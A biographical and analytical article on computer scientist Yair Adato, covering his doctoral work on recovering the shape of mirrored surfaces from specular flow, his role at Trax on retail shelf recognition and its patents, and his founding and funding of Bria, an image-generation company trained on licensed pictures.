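# Yair Adato: from computer vision research to founding Bria AI

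## Career outline and doctoral research on mirrored surfaces

Yair Adato is an Israeli computer scientist and the chief executive of Bria, a company that sells image-generating AI trained on licensed pictures. He studied at Ben-Gurion University of the Negev in Beer-Sheva. His biography in *Shape from Specular Flow*, a 2010 journal article by Adato, Vasilyev and colleagues, lists a bachelor's degree in mathematics and computer science from 2005, a master's in computer science from 2007 and a doctorate then under way. He then worked at Trax, which recognises products on shop shelves from photographs. By June 2013 he headed a research team there, and he later became chief technology officer. He co-founded Bria in 2020.

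Most of this work belongs to computer vision, the branch of computer science that extracts information from images and video. One of its old problems is reconstruction, which means working out the solid shape of what was in front of the camera from a flat photograph. Another is recognition, which means naming what a picture contains. Trax's business was fine-grained recognition, the harder case in which the candidates look almost alike, such as two sizes of the same soft drink.

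Image generation works in the opposite direction. A generative image model learns from many pictures and then makes new ones, usually from a text description. In a common design, developers add random noise to the training pictures and train a neural network to remove it. To make a picture, the program starts with pure noise and removes it gradually, guided by the text at each step. Everything such a model can draw derives from its training pictures, so it matters commercially whether their owners gave permission.

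Adato's doctoral research dealt with a difficult case of reconstruction, objects with mirror-like surfaces. It used geometry and differential equations, with no learning from examples. His supervisor was Ohad Ben-Shahar, who directed the university's computational vision laboratory (ICVL), and much of the work was joint with Todd Zickler's group at Harvard. According to the laboratory's project page, *Shape-from-Specular-Flow*, the Harvard side also included Zickler's student Yuriy Vasilyev and their colleagues Steven Gortler and Guillermo Canas. Adato is first author of the series' founding paper in 2007, the journal article in 2010 and the last paper in 2011. Vasilyev led a paper in 2008 and Canas another in 2009.

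### Why one picture is not enough

A picture of a mirrored object is a distorted picture of its surroundings. If a photograph shows a crooked window frame reflected in a metal panel, the frame may be crooked and the panel flat, or the frame may be straight and the panel dented. A viewer can't tell which from the photograph alone. With the right surroundings, any mirrored object can produce almost any picture. Anamorphic artists use this when they paint a smear that looks like a face when reflected in a polished cylinder.

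Earlier researchers mostly avoided the problem by controlling the surroundings. They followed a few bright highlights from a single lamp, or measured how the mirror distorted a known pattern. Stefan Roth and Michael Black worked with unknown surroundings in 2006, but their method chose from a predefined family of convex shapes, such as spheres of different radii. In *Toward a Theory of Shape from Specular Flow* (2007), Adato, Vasilyev and colleagues sought to recover the shape of any smooth mirrored object at every visible point, without knowing anything about its surroundings.

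They approached the problem through motion. When the surroundings turn relative to the object, the reflections slide across the image, and the pattern of that sliding is the specular flow. Each point of the mirror reflects one direction of the room. How fast a reflection slides past that point depends on how fast the room turns and on the mirror's shape, which determines how sharply the reflected direction changes from one point to the next. The speed does not depend on what is reflected, but the room needs enough detail to make the movement visible.

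The theory assumes that the camera and the surroundings are far away compared with the size of the bumps on the surface, so all lines of sight can be treated as parallel and a reflection depends only on direction. It also assumes that the camera and the object stay fixed relative to each other while the surroundings rotate, and that no part of the object reflects another part, which excludes shapes such as the inside of a deep bowl.

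### The two-dimensional case

In two dimensions, the object is a curve with height f(x), the camera points straight down at it, and the image is a line. The slope of the curve is f_x, and the rate at which the slope changes is f_xx.

Where the surface normal leans at an angle φ from the vertical, the law of reflection sends a vertical ray off at θ = 2φ. With the sign convention of the papers this gives

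tan(θ/2) = −f_x

Now let the surroundings turn at angular speed ω. The direction θ of some lamp changes at the rate ω, and its reflection moves along the image at a speed u. Differentiate both sides with respect to time, and use the fact that sec²(θ/2) equals 1 + f_x²:

½ω(1 + f_x²) = −u·f_xx

The curvature of the curve is κ = f_xx / (1 + f_x²)^(3/2). Solving for u therefore gives the flow that a known shape produces:

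u = −ω / (2κ√(1 + f_x²))

The task is the reverse one, with u measured and f unknown, so Adato and his co-authors rearranged the formula into a differential equation for the shape:

2u·f_xx + ω·f_x² + ω = 0

This is nonlinear, because the slope appears squared, but it is a Riccati equation of an easy sort. Put the slope on one side and the position on the other, integrate, and the result is

f_x(x) = tan(C − (ω/2)∫dλ/u(λ))

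where the integral runs from a starting point x₀ to x, and C is the arctangent of the slope at x₀. A further integration turns slopes into heights, up to the unknown distance from the camera.

This worked example is an illustration, not a result from the papers, though its dimensions match their chrome-sphere experiment. The profile is a circle of radius 2.5 cm, and the surroundings turn by an angle ω of 0.5°, or 0.00873 radians, per frame. For a circle, the flow formula reduces to u = ωf/2, where f is the height of the profile. At the centre f is 25 mm, so the reflections move about 0.109 mm per frame. At x = 1.5 cm the height is 20 mm and the movement drops to 0.087 mm. The slope at that point can be recovered from the movement by integrating 1/u from the centre, where the slope is zero, to x = 1.5 cm. Multiplied by ω/2, the integral is 0.6435 radians. The tangent of −0.6435 is −0.75, which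 matches the circle's true slope there, −15/20.

In the flow formula, u becomes infinite wherever the curvature is zero, which happens at every point where the curve changes from convex to concave. Reflections appear there in pairs and move rapidly apart, or move rapidly together and vanish. In two dimensions this causes no problem, because the solution contains 1/u, which is zero at such a point. The starting slope is known at the edge of a rounded object, where the surface runs parallel to the line of sight and the slope is therefore infinite. A change of variable keeps this infinity out of the arithmetic. If ω is known, two frames are enough.

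### Three dimensions and several rotations

For a real surface f(x, y), the reflected direction needs two angles and the flow has two components, u and v. The relation between them becomes

**ω** = J**u**

Here **u** is the flow, **ω** describes how the surroundings move in each direction, and J is a two-by-two matrix made of the first and second derivatives of f. The group called this the shape from specular flow equation. It is a pair of nonlinear partial differential equations that each involve both components of the unknown slope, and there is no general method for solving such a pair.

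The determinant of J shows where the trouble lies:

det J = 2K(1 + |∇f|²) / |∇f|

K is the Gaussian curvature, the product of the surface's greatest and least bending at a point. It is positive on a dome, negative on a saddle, and zero along the parabolic lines that separate dome-like regions from saddle-like ones. A sphere has no parabolic lines, but a dented dome always has some. The flow grows without limit as a reflection approaches a parabolic line, and it points the opposite way on the other side.

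One special motion makes the equations tractable, namely a rotation about the viewing direction itself. Describe the slope of the surface by its squared steepness h and its compass direction k. The pair then splits into

u·h_x + v·h_y = 0

u·k_x + v·k_y = ω

Both equations are linear, and neither contains the other's unknown. Adato and colleagues print 2ω in the general equation for k but ω in their worked solution for a sphere; the geometry requires ω. Along a reflection's path, the steepness of the surface stays constant, and the direction of the slope turns at the same rate as the room. The shape can then be worked out path by path if the slope is known at one point on each path.

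The speed ω need not be known in advance. Around the summit nearest the camera, reflections travel in closed loops. A reflection completes its loop in the time the room takes to make one full turn, so timing the reflection gives the speed.

A rotation is rarely exactly about the viewing direction, and in 2008 Vasilyev, Adato and colleagues removed that restriction in *Dense Specular Shape from Multiple Specular Flows*. The matrix J depends only on the shape, so flows from different rotations of the same object add up just as the rotations do. With suitable weights, the sideways parts of the rotations cancel, leaving the flow that a rotation about the viewing direction would have produced. Three flows are generally enough, or two if both rotation axes lie in one plane with the line of sight.

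Vasilyev and colleagues also found a way to choose the weights without knowing the rotations. Under a rotation about the viewing direction, the flow just inside the object's outline runs parallel to it, so the program tries different weights until the combined flow does the same. They tested the method only on computer-rendered surfaces, and they still entered the starting slopes by hand.

### What the experiments established

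The 2010 journal article brought this theory together and reported a physical test of it. Adato and colleagues placed a camera one metre from a chrome sphere 5 cm across, in a large lecture hall, and rotated the camera and sphere together about an axis close to the line of sight. They measured the flow with the Horn–Schunck algorithm, a standard method from 1981. The reconstructed surface differed from a true sphere by about 1% of the radius, roughly a quarter of a millimetre.

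That is a good figure, but a sphere is an easy object. It has no parabolic lines, so an ordinary algorithm could handle the flow. The experimenters also supplied the rotation speed, 0.5° a frame, because their setup produced none of the closed loops needed to estimate it, and they specified the starting slopes along a curve on the surface. They also reconstructed a more complicated, blob-like mirrored object, but had no measurements of its true shape and could only compare the result by eye.

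The harder shapes, with several peaks and saddles, existed only as computer models. The team rendered them in photographed surroundings and calculated the flow from the formula instead of measuring it from the images. These tests confirm that the mathematics can be inverted and that the numerical method is sound, including a step that reverses the flow in some regions so that the integration can cross parabolic lines. When the team added random noise to the flow in a preliminary trial, the reconstruction kept its overall form.

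The theory did not provide a way to obtain the flow. Programs that estimate optical flow, the movement of each image point from one frame to the next, normally assume that neighbouring points move in much the same way. On a dented mirror, that assumption fails along the parabolic lines. Adato and Ben-Shahar (2011), in *Specular Flow and Shape in One Shot*, describe how the algorithms damp the enormous velocities there, often to zero, and how the error spreads over the whole image.

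### A linear equation, a benchmark and a joint method

The need for starting slopes was the first of these weaknesses to yield. In 2009 Canas, Vasilyev and colleagues, in *A Linear Formulation of Shape from Specular Flow*, stopped describing the surface by its height and described it by its reflection vectors instead. At each image point a unit vector **r** gives the direction that the mirror reflects. The equation becomes

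(D**r**)**u** = **ω** × **r**

where D**r** records how **r** changes across the image and **ω** is now a single vector along the axis of rotation. Both sides are the velocity of the same reflected point, calculated once from the image and once from the turning room. The unknown **r** appears only to the first power, so the equation is linear for every rotation. The surface normal follows from **r** at once.

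The new form also provided a starting value without extra measurements. The reflection stands still where the mirror reflects the axis of rotation, so **r** is known, up to sign, at any point of zero flow. With a single flow, this value can't be carried to other points, because no path leads away from a point of zero flow. A second rotation about a different axis adds paths that cross those of the first, and Canas and colleagues proved that the information then reaches the entire visible surface. They could also recover unknown rotations by using a result from camera calibration and requiring the computed normals to form one continuous surface. In a rendered test, the normals were off by less than 0.1° except near the outline, where the error stayed below one degree. Their method still required the flow as input. The journal had accepted the 2010 article in June 2009, before the linear paper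 appeared that September, so the two are best read as parallel work.

Progress on estimating the flow required data with known answers. In 2010 Adato, Zickler and Ben-Shahar released a benchmark of such data. According to ICVL, they made mirrored objects of exactly known shape with a high-precision 3D printer and filmed them in a custom-built rig. Each item in the collection contains two to five frames, the true flow, the true heights and a map of the parabolic lines. Researchers could use the benchmark to measure an optical-flow program's errors on mirrored surfaces.

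Adato and Ben-Shahar used that benchmark for their 2011 "one shot" method. Their program estimates the flow and the surface together, instead of measuring the flow first and the shape afterwards. It adds a penalty when a moved image point changes brightness between frames, when the flow or the surface is rough, and when the two violate the linear equation. To reduce the total penalty, it alternates between improving the flow with the surface fixed and improving the surface with the flow fixed, working from a coarse image to a fine one. Its only starting guess is a sphere around the object.

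This worked on smooth bulging objects but initially failed on dented ones, partly because the program averaged velocities from the two sides of a parabolic line when it shrank the image. Those velocities pointed in opposite directions, so they cancelled. Adato and Ben-Shahar therefore stored the speed and direction of the flow separately, and allowed the speed to vary much more freely. They compared the flow with the output of a leading optical-flow program of the time (lower numbers are better).

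| Test | Error | Leading optical-flow program | One-shot method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real printed object | Direction | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| | Speed | 1.20 | 1.04 |
| Rendered object with parabolic lines, whole image | Direction | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| | Speed | 0.76 | 0.36 |
| Same object, near the parabolic lines | Direction | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| | Speed | 7.59 | 4.00 |

The gain is largest where the older programs did worst. When the two researchers fed the older program's flow into the equations of the journal article, they got no usable shape for either object, even when they entered starting slopes by hand. The one-shot method needed only two frames and no starting slopes.

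They called it the first practical method for real image sequences under unknown lighting, a claim that is fair only with some qualifications. The user still has to know the axis of rotation. The real object had no parabolic lines, and on the rendered object that did, the method recovered the shape with about twice the error. Refining the program also cannot remove one ambiguity. If the room turns about the viewing direction, a surface and a copy of it stretched to twice the height produce identical flows, so the result depends on the size of the sphere chosen as the first guess. The hand-entered slopes in the chrome-sphere test had resolved this ambiguity, and in the linear theory a second rotation resolves it.

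Research on mirrored objects has since largely shifted to a different approach. Typical methods in 2025 start with many photographs taken from known positions, then adjust models of the object's shape and its surroundings together until images rendered from them match the photographs.

### The Google fellowship

Google supported part of Adato's doctorate with a fellowship in computer vision, but published biographies give different years for it. The speaker page for Devcon, a developers' conference held in June 2013, lists 2011, while a biography from Trax lists 2015.

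Adato's Google fellowship cannot date from 2015, because *Announcing the 2015 Google European Doctoral Fellows* (Harper and List, 2015) names fifteen new fellows and mentions Adato separately as a former fellow already working in industry. It cannot date from 2010, the programme's first year in Europe, because *Google PhD Fellowships go international* (Spector, 2010) lists all the recipients without Adato. *After the award* (Johnson, 2011) reports 34 fellowships worldwide for 2011 but leaves the names to a separate document. The 2011 date therefore rests on the conference page, which is the earlier of the two biographies and the only one compatible with Google's lists. By the time of that conference, Adato had finished the doctorate and was already at Trax.

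## Trax: recognising products on shop shelves

Adato's talk at the June 2013 conference introduced programmers to computer vision, using the neighbourhood supermarket as its example. According to the abstract (Devcon, *Computer Vision 101*, 2013), his research team at Trax was building a fine-grained recognition engine that could identify almost any consumer product in a shop or kiosk. He also planned to show the audience how to build their own recognition engine with OpenCV, a free computer vision library.

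Trax sold information about shop shelves. A drinks company may have a contract for a particular place on the shelf, but the shop can put the bottles elsewhere, run out of them or display the wrong price. Manufacturers used to send people to check. With Trax, somebody photographed the shelf, and Trax's software turned the picture into a list of products and their positions.

Joel Bar-El and Dror Feldheim founded Trax at the end of 2010, with headquarters in Singapore and research in Tel Aviv. Bar-El told KrASIA, a business news site, that they held out for a multinational as their first client. Coca-Cola became Trax's first regular customer only in mid-2013, at about the time Adato was describing the engine.

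### His posts and his departure

An undated notice from Trax still lists Adato as research team leader and announces his keynote at IMVC, an Israeli machine vision conference, on how fine-grained detection differs from ordinary product detection. Another undated page, the programme for Trax's *The Next Frontiers in Retail Innovation*, lists him as "Chief Engineering Officer". Humantic AI's *Yair Adato*, a profile on a sales-research site, dates his time as chief technology officer from January 2017 to February 2020, and is the only source that gives months. Those dates are consistent with a press release from Trax (2019), which quotes him under that title in March of that year.

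According to Trax's leadership page, Adato was responsible for designing and implementing all the company's technology: the vision algorithms, the cloud systems, the mobile app and the data science.

That page doesn't reliably show when he left. It lists two chief technology officers, Adato and Youval Bronicki, with almost identical job descriptions. It also mentions Bar-El's move to executive chairman, which Trax (2021) announced on 20 January 2021, after Adato had co-founded Bria. Most likely Bronicki had taken over and nobody had removed Adato's profile. The same page also misdates his Google fellowship. February 2020 is the best available date for the end of his time as chief technology officer, though it comes from a single profile. Humantic AI also lists him as a "leadership consultant" to Trax until January 2023, so some connection may have continued for almost three more years.

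The leadership page also lists an earlier role as chief scientist of Vicomi (misspelled "Viscomi"), a company that developed analytics based on people's emotions to increase their engagement. His biography for the CVAM Workshop, a computer vision meeting, lists Vicomi among the companies he advised. He may have held both roles, or the two biographies may describe the same work differently.

### From a photograph to an alert

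In 2017 Trax's photographs of shelves came from phone apps, fixed cameras and robots, according to Vision Systems Design's *Computer vision company enabling retail store insights receives $64 million in funding* (2017). A manufacturer's representative with a phone can easily miss part of a shelf. The patent application *Using Augmented Reality for Image Capturing a Retail Unit* (Adato, Burdeynyy and colleagues, 2019) proposed guiding the user with a marking laid over the phone's live video.

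Fixed cameras removed the need for a visit. Zimberoff (2019), writing in Fortune, described Trax's model in *Retailers Are Using Cameras to Help Keep Their Shelves Stocked. Here's How* as a wireless, battery-powered device about the size of a thin pack of cards, mounted on the shelf edge. It sent eight images an hour, and the system deleted any that showed a face. Servers in the shop did the first processing before the data went to the cloud. A shop might need 500 to 600 cameras. With 500, it would produce 4,000 images an hour, so four such shops open twelve hours a day would exceed the 5 million images a month that Trax could recognise in 2017.

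One photograph rarely covers a whole display, so the software stitches overlapping photographs together. Otherwise it would double-count a bottle that appeared in two of them.

Next, the software has to find and identify each item. In a common design, one neural network draws a box around every product and a second classifies the contents of each box. Classification is harder because the network has to identify the particular stock-keeping unit, the trade's term for each separately sold item. Trax's software also checked for incomplete photographs and for products that were new to the system.

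The result is a map of what is actually on the shelf, which Trax calls a "realogram". The software compares it with the planogram, the plan of where each product should stand. According to Trax's *Simplify and Perfect Promotion Compliance*, this comparison detects missing items, extra items and products that have moved sideways, and the system then alerts staff. Zimberoff reported that when people took the photographs, an alert about a shortage arrived within a few hours.

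### What 96% accuracy means

In June 2017, Vision Systems Design reported that the system was about 96% accurate, in its coverage of a $64 million funding round. In January 2019, Zimberoff attributed the same figure to Trax, for shops with a full set of cameras. Neither explained how Trax had measured it.

If the accuracy figure means that the software names 96 of every 100 items correctly, it would misname 40 items on a display of 1,000. If ten items were in the wrong place, staff could receive about 50 alerts, about 40 of them false. Staff could learn to ignore the system despite its seemingly high accuracy.

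The reported results from shops are encouraging but limited. At Shufersal, Israel's largest supermarket chain, some key products could be missing for 45 hours before anyone restocked them. With Trax's cameras, the delay fell to 30 minutes, and sales rose by 3% to 5% in certain categories. But the 45 hours seems to be a bad case rather than an average. Trax had also started in only three Shufersal shops, and no comparison group was reported. Tesco had tried the system in two shops. Mitchell (2019) reported that Trax was running pilots with 25 retailers by July 2019, so the shelf camera was still largely on trial in Adato's last year as chief technology officer.

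### Patents on look-alikes and false alarms

Several Trax patents that name Adato as an inventor deal with these recognition errors. These patents are not evidence that Trax used the methods or that the methods worked well.

One group concerns bottles. Two sizes of the same drink often have the same shape and label, and a large bottle far from the camera can take up as much of the picture as a small one nearby. The method in *Identifying bottle sizes based on bottle proportions* (US 10,546,182) compares the lengths of two parts of the bottle's outline. Distance shrinks both parts by the same factor, so their ratio does not change.

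For example, two bottles might both have caps 28 mm wide, but one is 230 mm tall and the other 330 mm. Their heights are about 8.2 and 11.8 times the cap width. If a bottle in a photograph is 165 pixels tall and its cap is 14 pixels wide, the ratio is 11.8, so it is the larger bottle.

The patent's claims also cover using the bottle's size to determine the type of a different product on the same shelf. In the example, each pixel represents 2 mm at the bottle's distance, so a neighbouring box 100 pixels high is about 200 mm tall. That height could distinguish a family pack from an otherwise identical small one. A related patent by Adato, Adar and colleagues (US 10,956,711, 2021) is named after this second step, *Identifying products based on proportions of nearby bottles*. Like Adato's doctoral work, the approach uses geometry to get information that a surface's appearance does not provide.

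Other methods use clues from around the product. *Automatically Monitoring Retail Products Based on Captured Images* (2019), whose description many of these patents share, includes one for telling apart two products that look alike but sell in different price ranges. The software reads the price in the photograph and chooses the product whose range it falls in. This can fail when a price is wrong or a product is misplaced, which are among the faults the system is supposed to find. For example, the software could mistake a cheap bottle above an expensive bottle's label for the expensive one.

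In another method in the same document, the software tries again with contextual information if its confidence in its first answer is below a threshold. If it is confident enough in the second answer, it updates its stored model of the product, so that it may recognise the item without that information next time.

*Withholding Low Confidence Notification Due to Planogram Incompliance* (Adato and Taig, 2021), the application for US patent 12,056,756, addresses false alarms by adding a check before the software reports a discrepancy. If the planogram calls for product A and the software detects product B, it looks up whether it has mistaken A for B before. It can also consider the neighbouring products, the shop's stock records, when an employee last arranged the shelf and how experienced that employee was. From this it estimates how certain it is that the discrepancy is only a recognition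 error. The software sends the alert if that certainty is low, but if it is high, it withholds the alert and checks again with later photographs.

The system can also learn from discrepancies that disappear without anyone touching the shelf. In these cases the software was probably wrong, so it adds them to its record of products it confuses. This caution means that some real mistakes go unreported, at least for a while. People often confuse the same products that the software does, so when a worker really has put B in A's place, the system may not send an alert.

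A further application, *Comparing Planogram Compliance to Checkout Data* (Adato, Bronicki and colleagues, 2019), describes a system that combines shelf images from many shops with their sales records, estimates how much each kind of departure from the planogram affects sales, and recommends an action. The estimate needs care, because a well-run shop may both follow its planogram and sell more for unrelated reasons.

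The dates of these patents are a poor guide to when Adato worked at Trax, because a later application based on an old invention still names the original inventors, including those who have left. The alert patent was granted in August 2024, but its earliest filing dates from March 2019. Trea, a patent database, lists Trax grants naming him as late as May 2025. According to IPQwery, Trax filed a new bottle-size application naming him in July 2024.

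### The growth from 20 employees

Adato's biographies give him varying degrees of credit for Trax's expansion. For the CVAM Workshop, he wrote that he "took part in" its growth from 20 employees to a private start-up with over 850, worth more than $1 billion. *Speaker of the day* (2022), a profile by the picture-agency association CEPIC, describes him as "enabling" growth to close to 1,000 employees. In *Bria*, an interview with the business site Pulse 2.0, he said he had played "a pivotal role".

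The starting figure is plausible for a company that had no regular client before mid-2013. The two later figures may refer to different dates. No payroll record or company filing confirms any of them, but Trax clearly became large. Its valuation passed $1 billion in 2019, and by the time of Bar-El's interview with KrASIA it had raised $386.9 million, according to Crunchbase data cited by the site.

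The biographies blur the order of events. Adato was not yet chief technology officer when Trax had 20 employees. By March 2016, some ten months before the date given for his promotion, Trax already had 175 clients and a presence in 52 markets, according to Metro Atlanta CEO's *Atlanta-based Trax Appoints Steve Hornyak to Lead Expansion Across Americas* (2016). He contributed to that expansion as a researcher. Some of the later growth came from acquisitions, including three in 2019: LenzTech in China, the American shopping app Shopkick and the European image-recognition company Planorama.

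Bar-El attributed Trax's success to three of its founders' decisions. They chose a multinational as their first client, set up separate offices in Singapore and Tel Aviv, and raised early money from wealthy individuals instead of venture capital firms. He didn't mention Adato, but this is weak evidence against Adato's importance, because a chief executive asked about good decisions will naturally talk about strategy. The choice of Tel Aviv supports the view that Adato's work mattered, since Bar-El chose the city to find computer vision specialists and Adato led the research team there.

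Other people also built the technology. On its leadership page, Trax credits Bronicki with a central part in designing the technical architecture of its service platform, and each patent has several inventors, so "took part in" is the best-supported of the three descriptions. Adato led work on the recognition engine from an early stage and later ran the whole technical side, but other people largely handled the funding, sales and acquisitions.

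### Trax after Adato

Bar-El had told KrASIA that Trax planned to list its shares in the United States within about two years. In 2021 the company instead raised another $640 million privately, in a round led by SoftBank's Vision Fund 2 and the asset manager BlackRock. Justin Behar, who had joined when Trax acquired the American company Quri, became chief executive in January 2021.

By mid-2026 Trax had a largely new leadership. Gary Laben had been chief executive since March 2024, Karan Khanna ran products and technology, and neither founder was on the executive team. The company still had its computer vision centre in Tel Aviv and sold shelf recognition. In July 2025 it launched a version of the software that runs on the phone itself (Retail IT Insights, 2025).

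## Founding Bria and raising money for it

Adato started Bria in Tel Aviv in 2020, within months of leaving his job as Trax's chief technology officer. A press release from Bria (2022) names two founders, Adato and Gal Jacobi. Startupim's *Bria AI*, an entry in an Israeli start-up directory, gives the founding month as May. The directory created that entry on 21 October 2020, so Bria existed by then, two years before it publicly launched a product.

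Startupim lists a different co-founder alongside Adato, Assa Eldar. Eldar joined in 2022, according to an April 2023 TechCrunch interview available in translation as prog.world's *Startup wants to train AI to generate art on licensed pictures*. He therefore has the title of co-founder, though the company was already two years old when he arrived. In March 2025, TechCrunch's first report on Bria's new funding, reposted as Creative Collaboration's *Bria lands new funding for AI models trained on licensed data* (2025), stated that Adato and Eldar founded the company in 2023. Two days after that report, TechCrunch changed the year to 2020 and apologised for leaving out Jacobi. All Global News' *Bria Secures Funding for AI Models* includes the correction. NeuronFeed's *Gal Jacobi*, also a directory entry, lists Jacobi as co-founder and president.

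Adato's title was "Co-Founder" in the 2022 release and "Founder" in the company's funding announcements of 2024 and 2025. "Co-founder" is accurate, and he used "co-established" in his own biography for the CVAM Workshop.

He has also given two different reasons for starting the company. In the 2023 interview he described a business opportunity in using software to automate picture-making, which was complicated manual work that needed specialists. He later told Pulse 2.0 that he had founded Bria to create generative AI that respects artists and data owners. He may have had both aims from the start, but the business reason fits the early descriptions better. An undated speaker biography, Henry Stewart Conferences' *Dr Yair Adato*, presents Bria as a way for anyone to make photorealistic stills or videos in seconds without a camera or Photoshop, and mentions neither artists nor licences. The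 big lawsuits over image generators also came only in 2023, so in 2020 he had little to react against.

### Editing tools and the Getty partnership

Bria's first product altered existing pictures. According to the 2022 release, marketers could use its AI tools to adapt an image to their needs, on a platform for searching, customising and generating images. The Israeli technology site Geektime reported on 25 October 2022 that the company was emerging from "stealth", or working without publicity, under a headline that described the business as combining stock images and AI. Stock images are photographs that an agency licenses to many buyers. In a later version of the product, for example, a user could give a stock photograph a new background.

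On the same day, Bria announced a partnership with Getty Images, one of the largest stock agencies, which had banned the sale of AI-generated pictures on its site a month earlier. In an interview with The Verge, reproduced by TechYes (2022), Getty's chief executive, Craig Peters, announced the Bria tools and criticised companies for racing to sell AI art without thinking through the legal and ethical hazards. The two positions are compatible because a customer who edits a Getty photograph starts from a picture with a known owner and a licence, unlike users of the generators Peters was attacking. Getty's rival Shutterstock, by contrast, announced that day that it would integrate AI art.

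The companies agreed only to "explore" ways to use Bria's tools, and Getty would launch features at some later date. The release also did not mention a financial link between them. Digiday's *Startup debuts new AI models trained on Getty Images and other content* reported that Getty became a minority investor in Bria that autumn. Getty had not disclosed what it paid, but Digiday found a $2 million "purchase of a minority investment" in Getty's results for the third quarter of 2022. Later the same month, Digiday's *Getty Images gets into the generative AI race* gave the size of the Bria stake as $2 million without qualification. The figure is probably right, but it is inferred from one line in Getty's accounts.

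### The turn to licensed pictures

In a press release as early as October 2022, Bria's AI ethics expert, Ravit Dotan, named respecting copyright and reducing bias as commitments. But the release did not specify which pictures Bria had used to train its models.

That changed over the following winter. In February 2023 Getty sued Stability AI, the maker of the image generator Stable Diffusion, and accused it of training on 12 million Getty images without permission. In March Bria advertised a "responsibly sourced" product in the headline of an announcement with the chipmaker NVIDIA. By the April interview, Adato was distinguishing the company mainly by its practice of training only on licensed material. In September 2023 Bria released new foundation models, which are general-purpose models that customers can adapt. It had trained them on pictures from Getty and the marketplaces Alamy and Envato.

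Bria made licensing its central claim just as lawsuits made licensing valuable. The timing doesn't make the claim insincere, because agreements with large picture libraries take time to negotiate and Bria had probably begun negotiating before the first suits. But it is a reason not to assume that the later slogan applied to Bria in 2020.

The policy had drawbacks. PetaPixel judged in *New AI Image Generator Startup Takes a ‘Responsible’ Approach to Copyright* (2023) that early generators such as Bria's lagged far behind Midjourney, a leading generator of the time, in quality. Bria said in its February 2024 funding announcement that the training pictures also contained no public figures or trademarks. This protects customers from some lawsuits but limits what they can make.

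### Who supplies, who pays and what they get

Owners of pictures license them to Bria for training. Businesses that want to generate new pictures pay Bria, and Bria shares its revenue with the owners, half and half according to Digiday. A program estimates how much each training picture contributed to a generated one, and Bria divides the owners' half according to those estimates. Adato likes to compare this with Spotify, which pays musicians by the number of times people play their songs.

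The suppliers are mostly stock agencies, along with smaller photo libraries and individual artists. In March 2025, Bria said it had over 30, including Freepik and Depositphotos, while TechCrunch reported around 20 on the same day. Neither explained the difference. Since early 2024, the company has said its collection contains over a billion images.

The customers are businesses. A March 2024 post by NVIDIA mentions advertising agencies and retailers that need campaign pictures, and creative studios that produce or edit stock imagery. They can buy access in several forms:

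- an API, a connection through which the customer's own software sends requests to Bria's models and receives pictures back;
- the source code and weights, the weights being the numbers that a model has learned, so that the customer can run the model on its own computers;
- fine-tuning, which means training a model further on the customer's own pictures so that its output matches the brand;
- plug-ins for design programs such as Photoshop and Figma.

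Adato told TechCrunch that customers pay for the APIs by subscription and by use, and that they own their data and whatever they generate. Bria also promises to indemnify customers, taking on the legal liability if somebody sues them over copyright or privacy.

Selling the weights complicates the revenue-sharing scheme, because Bria can't simply count the pictures a model makes once it runs on a customer's own machines. According to NVIDIA, Bria therefore requires all customers to take part in the attribution programme, even those that have trained the model further.

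The weights matter because licensed data alone soon stopped setting Bria apart. Adobe and Shutterstock already offered indemnities in 2023. In the same month as Bria's new models, Getty and NVIDIA launched a generator trained only on Getty's library, with full indemnity. Getty was now Bria's shareholder, supplier and competitor. Bria could still offer the model itself, and in 2024 Adato argued against keeping such models in a "walled garden". By October 2026, anyone could download the weights of a recent Bria model for non-commercial use, but commercial use required a paid agreement, according to Comfy Org's *Fibo-2.0*.

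The licensing claim has some outside support. Fairly Trained is a nonprofit that certifies developers who license the copyrighted material they train on. It had certified models from nine companies, including Bria, when Scientific American published *This Computer Scientist Seeks a Future Where AI Development Values Copyright*. The certificate concerns permission to use the pictures and doesn't show whether their owners received a fair payment.

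### The funding rounds

Start-ups usually raise a small "seed" round first, then larger rounds with letters, Series A and Series B.

| Date | Round | Amount | Lead investors | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2021 | Seed | $2.5 million | Entrée Capital | None given |
| 21 February 2024 | Series A | $24 million | GFT Ventures, Intel Capital, Entrée Capital | Text-to-video, the developer platform, global operations |
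| 13 March 2025 | Series B | $40 million | Red Dot Capital | The platform; extending attribution to music, video and text |
| 17 September 2025 | Series B extension | Undisclosed | Bright Pixel Capital | The platform; better fine-tuning; extending attribution to music and text |

The seed figure comes from Startupim and the rest from company releases. According to Bria (2024), the Series A investors also included the advertising group Publicis, Getty, Samsung Next and several Japanese and Korean funds. Bria's Series B release (2025) names Maor Investment and four earlier backers: Entrée, GFT, Intel and IN Venture, the fund of the Japanese company Sumitomo. Adato told TechCrunch that most of the $40 million would go into product development.

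Bria said its Series B brought its total funding to $65 million. Globes' *Israeli visual generative AI co Bria raises $40m* and CTech's *Bria secures $40 million Series B to scale licensed AI content platform* repeated the figure, but both closely follow Bria's release and don't confirm it independently.

The $65 million total is too low if the announced rounds were all new money. The Series A and Series B add up to $64 million, which leaves only $1 million for everything before 2024. The seed round alone was $2.5 million, and adding it gives $66.5 million, Startupim's total. According to the April 2023 interview, Bria had by then raised $10 million from Entrée, IN Venture, Getty and a group of Israeli private investors, which would bring the total to $74 million.

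The funding tracker StartupIntros (2023) lists the $10 million as a single round announced on 13 April 2023, the day TechCrunch published the interview. The figure is probably a running total recorded by mistake as a new investment.

One possible explanation is that the $24 million included earlier money. Early backers often invest through agreements that convert into shares at the next large round, and a company may count the converted amount as part of that round. If about $9 million of the Series A was converted this way, the new cash was about $15 million and the $65 million total is correct. Entrée, IN Venture and Getty appear among both the early investors and the Series A investors, which fits this explanation, but they may just as well have put in new money. Bria has not explained the discrepancy.

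The extension causes a larger error. In its announcement, Bria (2025) mentions $40 million only as the size of the round that Bright Pixel, the investment arm of the Portuguese group Sonae, was joining. Startupim correctly marks the amount as undisclosed, but lists the March investors for the September extension and omits Bright Pixel. A tracker that also copies the March amount will count $40 million twice and reach an unsupported total of $104 million. The defensible range is $65 million to $74 million, plus whatever Bright Pixel invested.

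### Investors with a second interest

Getty's involvement can be read as an endorsement. Its business depends on copyright in photographs, and it was suing an AI company over this question, yet it invested in Bria and supplied it with pictures. It invested again in the Series A, after launching its own image generator.

But Getty also gains if the market accepts that AI developers must pay for pictures, even if Bria never makes a profit. A working company that trains only on licensed images helps Getty argue that Stability AI could have done the same, and $2 million is a small amount to spend on that. Getty's investment is therefore better evidence that Bria had the licences it described than that Bria would succeed commercially.

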